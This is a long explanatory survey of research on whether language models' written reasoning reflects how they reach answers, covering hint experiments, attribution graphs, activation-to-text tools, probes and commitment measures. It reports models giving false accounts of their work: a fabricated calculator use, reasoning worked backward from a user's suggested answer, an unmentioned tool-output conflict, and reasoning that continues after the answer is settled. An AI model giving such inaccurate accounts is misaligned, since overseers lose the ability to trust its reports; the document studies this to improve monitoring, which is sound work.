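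Training helped much less with other changes to the input. When the simulator had to predict answers to related questions, such as the same question with "most" changed to "least", its accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the answers becoming more predictable, since a simulator that didn't see the reasoning also improved. Training on hints did not help with these questions, or vice versa. Training also helped little with hints against an answer. When a fake programmer's comment marked an option as incorrect, the G-mean for Qwen3-235B rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. The model seems to have learned to report a familiar type of influence, and there is little sign yet that it can describe its own decisions more generally.

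Other methods try to stop the hint's influence without changing the reasoning. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance, meaning that the answer changes with the user's stated preference when it should stay the same, and describe training that penalises this change directly. Luo and colleagues' method requires no training. A helper model lists the pieces of information in the question, deletes any that the explanation did not cite as influencing the answer, and gives the original model the shortened question in a new conversation. On the hint questions, the correlation between a piece of information's effect on the answer and how often the explanation cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

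This works well when the unmentioned information is a stranger's guess or an applicant's gender, but it could do harm when the explanation omits something relevant. If the refund assistant wrote only about the age of the order, the helper would delete the leak, and the customer would get a refusal with a faithful explanation.

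## An addition done one way and explained another

In a hint experiment, the researcher knows one thing that influenced the answer because she put it in the prompt. Ordinary questions have no planted hint, so checking a model's explanation requires finding out how it reached the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by examining the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, as it added 36 and 59.

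The model gets 95 in one forward pass, without writing any working. Lindsey and colleagues found that it runs a rough calculation and an exact one side by side. The rough path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The exact path handles only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough path can be off by three because the last digit corrects any error smaller than five.

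When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The paths the researchers found contain no carrying step.

The memorised step for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. When the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to predict the year, which is 1959 plus 36. The same component is active there, and swapping it for the one that handles 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

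### How an attribution graph is built

Researchers call a map of such paths an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to make one. A model's own neurons are hard to read because many respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks with a larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. If $x^k$ is the running vector at layer $k$ and $f^l$ is the real feed-forward output at layer $l$, then

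$$u^k = \text{JumpReLU}(E^k x^k), \qquad \hat{f}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} D^{k \to l} u^k$$

Here $E^k$ reads the running vector, JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and $u^k$ holds the feature strengths at layer $k$. The matrix $D^{k \to l}$ writes the features' contributions to layer $l$, and $\hat{f}^{\,l}$ imitates $f^l$. Training penalises both inaccurate imitation and the use of many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which the researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them.

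The team builds a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward blocks. This model copies the original only roughly. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the team adds back what the replacement misses at each layer as an error term that nobody can interpret. The team also copies the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, from the original run. These corrections force the outputs to match exactly, but the two models may still compute them differently.

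With attention held fixed, the link from an active feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = u_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The links into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the least influential features and links. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

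This additive structure also explains why the model needs a memorised table. Suppose a single feature had to respond whenever two numbers add up to 5. Its input is a contribution $g$ from the first number plus a contribution $h$ from the second, and

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that responds to 1+4 and 2+3 will therefore also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, which don't add up to 5. The model needs an intermediate step, which the features for particular pairs of digits provide.

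A finished graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers reverse the sign of a group of features in that model and see what changes. When they did this to the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which is roughly the same size as the original answer but ends in the digit that 9 plus 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features changed the size of the answer but did not affect the last-digit path. The two paths therefore seem to be separate in the original model, although the account of how each digit arises is less exact than the 98 alone would suggest.

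Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does and don't explain why it attends to one position and not another. The addition case is good evidence that a model can calculate an answer one way and describe a different method, but it can't show how often this happens.

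### A square root and a cosine

The model explained the sum after it had answered. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which the reasoning came before the answer and could have affected it.

In one case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. Its reasoning gave the right value, and the graph showed that it really had computed the square root of 64.

The other two involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one run it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the researchers think the model guessed. They can't rule out some calculation their method missed, such as a bias toward values that are common among cosines.

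In the last case, the problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader who checked roughly might well have accepted 0.8.

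The researchers then changed the answer that the user suggested. The cosine reasoning ended on the new suggestion every time, while the square root of 64 still came out as 8, with some second-guessing along the way. Anyone can run this second test, since it only requires changing the prompt. The graph also shows how the suggestion reached the answer: it determined an intermediate value, and the written steps led from that value to the suggested answer. The graph doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, unlike an auditor examining an unfamiliar failure.

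### False report or lack of access

The carrying story is a false account of what happened inside the model, although the model did combine the 6 and the 9. This doesn't settle whether the model could have given a better account.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model lacked the insight to do so. Training shaped its way of adding by adjusting its weights until its predictions improved. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying. Neither process required the explanation to match the mechanism. Anthropic notes that people, similarly, don't know in detail how their own brains work.

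This is the more likely reading, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers traced what produced "95" but not what produced the sentence about carrying. They could test this more directly by changing the features for the last digits while the model writes its explanation. If the explanation stayed the same, that would suggest it doesn't depend on the mechanism.

Models may also have some access to their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, reports evidence of this. In that line of work, models could sometimes name a concept that researchers had added to their activations. But naming a concept is probably much easier than describing how two calculations combine.

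The two readings call for different remedies. If the model has no access to its mechanism, instructing it to be honest can at best get it to say that it doesn't know how it got the answer. Training it to give better explanations might make them more convincing without making them more accurate. If it does have access and describes carrying anyway, training might fix the problem, but people would also have more reason to distrust its other reports about itself.

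The model's lack of access to its own activations is a weaker defence in the cosine cases. It could have told from its context alone that it had not called a calculator, and the user's suggested answer was in the prompt.

The carrying explanation is also a valid proof that the answer is 95. Someone who only wants to check the sum can follow it line by line, and it doesn't matter to them that the model added the numbers differently.

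### Translating activations into text

Attribution graphs take a lot of skilled work to read. Several newer tools use a language model to describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both to minimise

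$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. A description that allows a good reconstruction should contain much of the information in $h$. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, the finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. They stay readable largely because the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude.

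The team used the method on an arithmetic problem during its checks of Claude Opus 4.6. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to that result. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends with 91" already active while the model read the question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only as the model gave its answer, so the team took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

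In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, because they could check those against the text. Claims about what the model was considering are harder to check.

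One way to check such a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour follows. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's state. Odd answers were then more common than after a random change of the same kind. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

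*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that verbalisation tools may need training on the same kind of data as the model they inspect, which would make sense if they drew on their own knowledge rather than on the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start their verbaliser from a copy of the inspected model, but they accept that it could still infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

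Activation oracles, a related tool, answer questions about activations but don't indicate how confident their answers are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate that confidence. The oracles had to find a secret word that had been trained into a model but never appeared in its outputs. The best method was to list the possible words and have the oracle score each one. An auditor can do this only when she knows the possible answers. For the addition problem, someone would need to have already thought of the two parallel paths.

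The Jacobian lens is a simpler readout that applies one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report early results in which a new version of the lens recovers the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version.

None of these readouts replaces the attribution graph in the addition case. A description taken at the equals sign might mention 95, or even a number ending in 5. But the model's explanation that it carried a digit is wrong about the algorithm, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method can't reveal the algorithm a model uses.

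### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the previous year from its long-standing aim of explaining neural networks completely to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations had proved hard to reach, while the need for partial answers had grown. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also wanted to know what its models had been "thinking" during real incidents, including their attacks on outside computer systems.

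Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a more cautious use of tools that translate activations into text, in which researchers take ideas about a model's behaviour from the descriptions and then confirm them by other methods.

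A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Not everyone agrees that the older aim is out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that most neurons can now be understood even in very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could trace a sum like 36 + 59 through the model's own neurons, without a replacement model and the errors it introduces.

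## Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition after it had given the answer. A reasoning model writes its reasoning first, but it may settle on an answer before the reasoning ends. If the model would give the same answer after the first sentence as after the last, it didn't need most of the text to reach it. Commitment is the point in a run after which the model's eventual answer no longer changes. Researchers locate this point in several ways, which don't all measure the same thing.

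### Three ways to name the answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. The team then used three methods to try to predict each model's final answer from only the first part of its reasoning.

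One method is an attention probe. An ordinary linear probe reads the activations at a single token, while an attention probe reads all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. In outline, if $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$,

$$\alpha_j \propto e^{q \cdot h_j}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j V h_j$$

Training sets $q$ and $V$, the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1, and $c$ gives a score for each option. The team trained the probe on stretches of reasoning of random length, using the model's own final answer as the label even when it was wrong. On R1's MMLU-Redux reasoning, the best probe predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe reached 32%, barely better than chance, which suggests that only some tokens contain information about the answer.

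A probe this flexible might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random labels, which scored only 28%. This is weak evidence against that possibility, because random labels give a probe nothing to learn and it would have scored near chance either way.

Forced answering needs no training. The researcher cuts the reasoning off at some point, adds the marker that normally ends it, and writes the start of an answer in the required format, so that the next token should be a letter. The researcher then reads the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D. The method uses the model's own answer, but interrupting the reasoning puts the model in an unusual situation. In two smaller models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, although the probe could still read the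 final answer there.

In the third method, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted from the text so far which option R1 or GPT-OSS would choose. It was instructed not to solve the question, not to treat discussion of an option as a preference for it, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not clearly indicate a choice.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or forced answering can identify the answer well before this monitor can. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% from the start of R1's reasoning. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. The word "performative" needn't imply an intention to deceive. The team attributes the behavior to training, which mainly rewards correct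 answers and doesn't reward a model for telling the reader early on how confident it is.

### Easy questions and hard ones

To compare models and datasets, the team measured how quickly each method became more accurate as the reasoning went on. They divided each chain of thought into twentieths, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and compared the slopes:

$$\text{performativity} = \left| \Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}} \right|$$

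If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the whole chain of thought while the monitor's rises from 30% to 90%, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.6, and the performativity is 0.5. The answer was readable inside the model almost from the start but appears in the text only gradually. If both accuracies rise from 30% to 90%, the performativity is zero, because the answer becomes readable inside the model at the same rate as it appears in the text.

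| Model and questions | Probe vs monitor | Forced answer vs monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU questions mostly need recall, and R1 seems to have the answer before it writes anything. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, it seems to work out the answer as it writes. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA-Diamond score is still about half its MMLU score. The GPQA-Diamond figures come from probes trained only on MMLU questions, and the probes were right just 68% of the time for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. Forced answering doesn't have this problem, and it gives the same ordering.

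The score has two limitations. Because it compares slopes, it would be zero if the monitor stayed a constant distance behind the probe throughout. It also depends on a monitor that isn't allowed to use its own knowledge. On an easy question, anyone who knows the subject can guess that R1 will choose the right answer without reading its reasoning or activations. The gap therefore measures how little the text discloses, which is what matters if an auditor has only the text, but it doesn't show that R1's answer was hard to predict.

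The difficulty of a question also depends on the model. The team repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The probe was accurate almost immediately on the full-size R1, but on the smallest model it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models fell in between and differed little from each other. R1 may be able to answer some questions from memory that a small model has to work through in writing. If this pattern continues, stronger models will need written reasoning for fewer questions.

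If a probe can read the answer early, a company could save money by stopping the model there. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's choice as the answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. The paper's abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively, "with similar accuracy", which may reflect other thresholds.

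### Does "wait" mean that the model is reconsidering?

Reasoning models often write things like "wait" or "let me reconsider". These phrases may be signs of uncertainty, because models seem to reconsider less often when their answer is settled from the start. Boppana and colleagues picked out the chains of thought in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which was 215 of 522 for R1 on MMLU-Redux. They had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. For R1, such steps made up 2.0% of the confident chains and 4.5% of the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%.

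The paper's abstract says these turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. That wording is too strong, because the confident chains still contain about half as many turns per step. An apparent change of mind is some evidence of real uncertainty, but a reader can't assume that any particular one reflects it.

Sometimes the probe's reading changes along with the text. On a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3, R1 began by treating the code as Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the matching answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's reading changed at around the same time. Across all the data, the evidence for this pattern was mixed. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe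 as in other stretches, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the size of the window.

### The sentence where the answer settles

If a model can answer a question without reasoning, its answer will look settled from the start. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded such questions by keeping only runs in which the model was wrong when it had to answer immediately and reasoning made it much more confident. They used three mid-sized open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B) on problems in mathematics, logic and science.

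The team forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises confidence the most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In 3,119 runs of gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence of a sudden change. The existence of a largest increase would not be enough to show this, because every run has one, even if confidence rises evenly. Confidence also clustered near its starting and final levels, with little in between.

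Gemma usually reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The model made more difference than problem difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues had found a strong effect of difficulty. The findings may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues had removed the easy questions that produced most of that effect.

Before the boundary, the models often seriously considered other answers. In many runs of gpt-oss-20b, forced answering gave a confident wrong guess that the model later abandoned, and runs with such guesses were more than twice as long as runs without them. Separate runs on the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong guesses, which would be surprising if the guesses were random. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. This is further reason to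 doubt that these words mark real changes in the reasoning, although counting opening words is a cruder method than having a model look for such changes.

The team also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed some of its numbers. In the other, they kept the whole text and changed only numbers after the boundary. With 20% of the numbers altered, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs in the first condition and 95% in the second. With half altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

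The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven because changing the later text leaves all the decisive reasoning intact for the model to read. Heavy changes to the later text still altered more than a quarter of the answers. Scalena and colleagues describe the later text as epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. That description fits the unaltered runs, where confidence stayed high to the end, but the model still reads the later text, and errors in it can change the answer.

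### The last time the answer changes

The largest jump in confidence needn't be the last change of answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, ignored confidence and recorded only which answer the model gave when forced after each sentence. If $A_i$ is the answer after sentence $i$, the last switch is at

$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

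For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed in 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch. These averages cover four very different tasks, and "decide early" describes only some of them well. The forced answer never changed in 98% of cases where the model had to choose a tool, in 59% of multiple-choice questions, and in 19% of mathematics problems with numerical answers.

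Forced answers also fluctuate within a run. On the numerical problems, Qwen3-4B's answer switched about seven times per run, often returning to its previous value within three sentences. When Datta and colleagues counted a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences, the average fell to fewer than two switches. Researchers who treat every brief switch as a real change will place commitment too late, but too much smoothing may hide a real change.

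An answer can also be stable without being well founded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model got 5% right, yet its forced answer never changed in 39% of cases. It seems to have guessed at the start and kept the guess. Early stability was therefore a poor sign here that the model knew the answer.

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly without identifying the answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B's activations after only four tokens of reasoning on mathematics problems. Given one run that would end correctly and one that wouldn't, the probe ranked them in the right order 84% of the time. Much of this could come from recognising hard problems, since the model solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. The probe's figure was lower within each group, at 77%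 for easy problems and 72% for hard ones. A model can be likely to reach a correct answer before it has worked that answer out, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model had already committed to a particular answer.

### A definition of commitment

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, offer the most exact definition, for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. At any point $\xi$ in a run, the model gives some probability to continuing with "Verdict: yes" and some to "Verdict: no". If $S$ is the logarithm of that probability, the model's preference is

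$$\delta(\xi) = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

A positive $\delta$ favours yes, and a value of 2 means that yes has about 88% of the probability that the two share. Let $\tau_{\text{onset}}$ be the first token at which a reader can tell what the answer is, $a_t$ the answer the model prefers at token $t$, and $a^*$ the answer it finally gives. The moment of commitment is

$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{\, t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t = a^*,\ |\delta_t| \ge 2,\ a_s = a^* \text{ for all } s \in [t, \tau_{\text{onset}}) \,\}$$

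Commitment is the first point where the model clearly prefers its eventual answer and after which it never prefers the other one. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and onset.

If the model always picks its most likely next token, restarting it from the middle of a run and checking whether it reaches the same answer can't show when it settled on that answer. A restart from any point reproduces the rest of the run exactly, so the model would appear committed from its first token. Measuring the probability of both answers is less simple but avoids this problem.

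Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in a five-line template that ended with a verdict on whether the sum of four numbers was even, or compared two sums in a similar format. Across four versions of the task, the answer was settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which came after about 37 to 54 tokens. In a replication with more tightly controlled formatting, this lead fell to between 3.5 and 5 tokens for the three even-sum versions and to 14 for the comparison.

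The short leads are weaker evidence of an early decision than they seem, because in the original template the line just before the verdict already states whether the total is even. A lead of four tokens may mean only that the model had just written the answer in other words. The longer leads are harder to explain this way, but they depend on the template, so none of these numbers measures how far ahead models decide in general.

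The definition also can't be applied until the run ends, because the preference could still reverse before then. The team tested a simple live rule that stopped as soon as $\delta$ passed the threshold and had kept the same sign for the last three available positions. In the three versions of the even-number task, the preferred answer at that point matched the eventual one only 51 or 52% of the time, which is about chance. On the comparison task, it matched 95% of the time. The model's preference in the even-number tasks reversed between two and seven times per run on average, often after appearing firm. Rules tuned on other runs of the same task were right 90 to 100% of the time, but they would need retuning for each new task.

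### The word about to come

The strongest objection to the probe results, raised in November 2026, is that a probe that seems to detect the model's decision may only be detecting the next word the model will write. Reasoning about a multiple-choice question usually names several options, and just before the model writes one of those names, its activations must contain the information needed to write it.

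Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed a test to tell the two apart. Suppose the possible answers are Ada, Ben and Cleo, and the model will eventually choose Cleo. Partway through, it is about to write "Ben", and it hasn't yet mentioned Cleo. At that point the next name and the final answer differ, so one probe trained to predict the next name and another trained to predict the final answer should give different results. The researchers trained both probes on the same activations and compared how far each one exceeded chance:

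$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\text{Acc}_{\text{next}} - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}_{\text{final}} - \tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of candidates, suitably averaged where it varies. The next name in this test is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that only learned to avoid the right one would already score $1/(K-1)$.

On DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles whose surface features don't reveal the answer, the probe predicted Qwen3.5-4B's next mention with .966 accuracy (chance was .234). From the same activations, it predicted the final answer with only .221 accuracy (chance was .186). Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at .867 for the next mention and .240 for the final answer.

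The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it. In Qwen3.5-4B, probe accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before. Two tokens after the name, it fell to .389. A researcher who probed only the token before the name would have reported a strong signal of the decision.

To check whether the score for the final answer was low only because the probe was insensitive, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, accuracy rose to .317, so the probe could detect a fairly weak signal of that form. The model might still represent its eventual answer in another form that this probe can't detect.

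### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues then ran a test closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, using an attention probe over the whole text so far. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. This time the final answer was much easier to decode. At one layer, the probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 for the next option mentioned.

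This result supports the earlier findings in two ways. First, the probe predicted the final answer 40 points better than the baseline before the model had mentioned any option letter. Second, on the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12%. This second finding is far better evidence than the random-label control that such probes detect the model's answer rather than compute their own.

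However, the sizes of the two scores aren't directly comparable. The final answer stays the same throughout a run, while the next mention keeps changing, so the final answer is an easier target for a probe that pools information from the whole text.

Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because between the two experiments they changed the model, the task, the kind of probe, the positions it read and the prompt, and switched on the model's reasoning mode. They tried to separate the effects of model and task by running both Qwen models on both tasks under the same procedure. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably for either model, so half of the comparison produced no usable results. The researchers rightly don't treat this as evidence that the information was missing, since a probe that failed to learn isn't evidence either way.

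The remaining new combination, Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, again favoured the final answer. This result is weaker evidence because the team rewrote its rules for that run after a training check failed. If this result holds up, the same model gives opposite results in the two set-ups, so the difference between the models can't be the whole explanation. The largest model in any of these tests had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than R1.

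The objection doesn't overturn the finding about R1, because in the "New World Order" case the probe was confident before R1 had written any reasoning. Forced answering, which uses no probe, also recovered R1's answers early on MMLU-Redux. Because of the objection, though, a researcher who decodes an answer option partway through a chain of thought needs to show that the model wasn't just about to mention that option.

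### From predicting an answer to changing it

Forced answering and probes support different conclusions about commitment. If a model reliably gives its eventual answer when cut off after the third sentence, it didn't need the rest of the text to reach that answer. A probe supports only the weaker conclusion that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer. Neither method shows that the model had stopped weighing alternatives. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the forcing prompt itself pushes the model to settle on an answer it might otherwise have kept considering.

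Boppana and colleagues found that their probe's confidence closely matched how often it was right. At 90% confidence, it should therefore be wrong about one time in ten, as it was on the Python question, where R1's later reasoning changed the answer. Stopping every run at that confidence level would save a lot of tokens, but it would also prevent later reasoning from making such corrections.

Attempts in these studies to change the answer by changing an internal state have mostly failed. Zhang and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the direction that best predicted $\delta$. The largest push moved $\delta$ by about 0.1 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6, and changed none of the written answers in a small test.

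Han and colleagues also failed to change the model's answer by steering along their probe's direction. Even when they steered just before the model wrote its answer, the answer stayed the same in all 400 cases. In a separate exploratory test, they replaced the model's whole state just before it named one candidate with its state from just before it named another. The next name switched to the other candidate 70% of the time, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. In these puzzles, at least, the state that controls the next name seems to have little effect on the final answer, though the researchers hadn't set a limit in advance for how small an effect would count as none. However, Cox and colleagues, whose 2026 work Han and colleagues cite, report steering answers that a model had settled on before it began to reason, so early states may control the outcome in some settings.

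The shop with the leaking kettle could use forced answering on its refund assistant. If the assistant already answers "refuse" after one sentence in nearly every refused case, staff will know they can't rely on the remaining paragraphs to explain the refusal. They still won't know whether the customer's tone, the age of the order or a misread policy caused it, or whether correcting a later sentence would change the answer.

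## Removing steps from the written reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, test whether removing one sentence from a model's written reasoning changes its answer. In one example, a 61-year-old man falls ill two weeks after a cardiac catheterisation. An AI system lists his findings, including mottled skin on his feet, kidney injury and a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. It concludes that cholesterol has blocked his small blood vessels and answers B. The test is whether it would still answer B without the sentence about eosinophils. Across 486 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, deleting a single sentence from the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6-R changed its answer only 1.7% of the time.

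The researchers told each model to think step by step, then split its response into sentences. For each sentence, they gave the model the question again along with all the other sentences, and asked for an answer. A step is necessary if removing it alone changes the answer. They also gave the model the question with only one of its sentences. A step is sufficient if the model then gives its original answer. If $N$ is the share of steps that are necessary and $S$ the share that are sufficient, the overall score is

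$$N \times (1 - S)$$

A score of 1 means that every step is necessary and none is enough alone. Claude got 93.4% of the medical questions right, but only 1.7% of its steps were necessary ($N$) and 88.9% were enough alone ($S$), so its score was about 0.002. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning with such a low score "decorative".

The 1.7% is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. Claude's medical answers averaged 5.8 steps, so perhaps as many as one response in ten contained such a sentence.

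### Where deleting a step changed the answer

The study covered 16 models and up to six tasks. The table gives the share of necessary steps for some of them.

| Model | Film-review sentiment | School mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% | – |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
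| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% | 73.2% |

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek trained R1-32B to imitate the full-size R1's reasoning. The researchers also count the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok-4 as lacking this kind of reinforcement learning, but xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained that mode, and the researchers classified it by its behaviour in these same tests.

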